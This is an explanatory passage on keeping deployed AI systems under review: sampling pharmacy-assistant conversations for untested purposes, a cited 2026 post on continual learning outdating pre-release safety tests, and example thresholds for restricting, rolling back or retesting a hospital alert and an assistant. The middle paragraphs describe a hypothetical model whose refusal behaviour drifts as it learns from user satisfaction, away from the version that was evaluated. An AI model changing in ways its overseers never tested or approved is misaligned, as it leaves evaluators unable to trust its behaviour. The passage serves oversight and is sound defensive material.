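A detector that looks for unusual text could easily miss a pharmacy customer's move from a late delivery to a question about two medicines, because the customer uses ordinary words for the new purpose too. The pharmacy chain can instead have people sort a random sample of conversations by purpose each week, with personal details removed, and compare the purposes they find with those it tested. If one conversation in 200 concerns an untested purpose, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one such conversation. The sample should include conversations without complaints, because a customer who receives bad advice may not realise it.

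Some future assistants may also change while people use them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts today's chatbots, whose weights stay fixed between updates, with models that would adjust their weights after each interaction. In one of its scenarios, users object when a model refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. A model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, though nobody attacked it or decided to change it. The results of tests run before release then describe only an earlier version of the model. In January 2026, the post described continual learning at scale as some way off for the most advanced models.

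The post suggests logging what a model learns and requiring new tests when it drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested, though it describes both ideas as incomplete. Distance between weights would be a poor measure of drift, as the random changes to Tiny Aya's weights showed. Repeating a fixed set of behavioural tests would be better. The post notes that a model could learn from the tests, but a developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. Collecting the updates, testing them together and releasing them as a new version is safer still, because continual learning can then be handled like any other modification.

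### When to restrict, roll back or retest

As in a staged release, the hospital and the pharmacy chain should set their limits in advance. The ones below are examples.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Readings stop arriving or use the wrong unit | Hide the scores and use the old early-warning score until the feed works |
| In any week, the alert sounds for fewer than 6% or more than 15% of patients, when 10.7% is normal | Investigate within a day; retest if nobody can explain it |
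| The alert catches 41 or fewer of the last 60 patients who deteriorated | Restrict it to wards where a nurse also checks every patient, and retest |
| The hospital plans new monitors, new record software or a new definition of deterioration | Retest before the change takes effect |
| A failure appears soon after a software update | Roll back to the previous version |
| More than 1% of sampled conversations serve an untested purpose | Send those questions to a pharmacist until the chain has tested the assistant on them |
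| The assistant gives advice that could have killed someone | Switch off that kind of advice at once |

Rolling back helps only if the update caused the failure. If the cause is a new scanner or a different mix of patients, the previous version will probably fail as well, and it may lack fixes in the update. Restricting the system is the better first step because it works before anyone knows the cause. The hospital should also rehearse the rollback, since the previous version may be unable to read data formats introduced after it was replaced.
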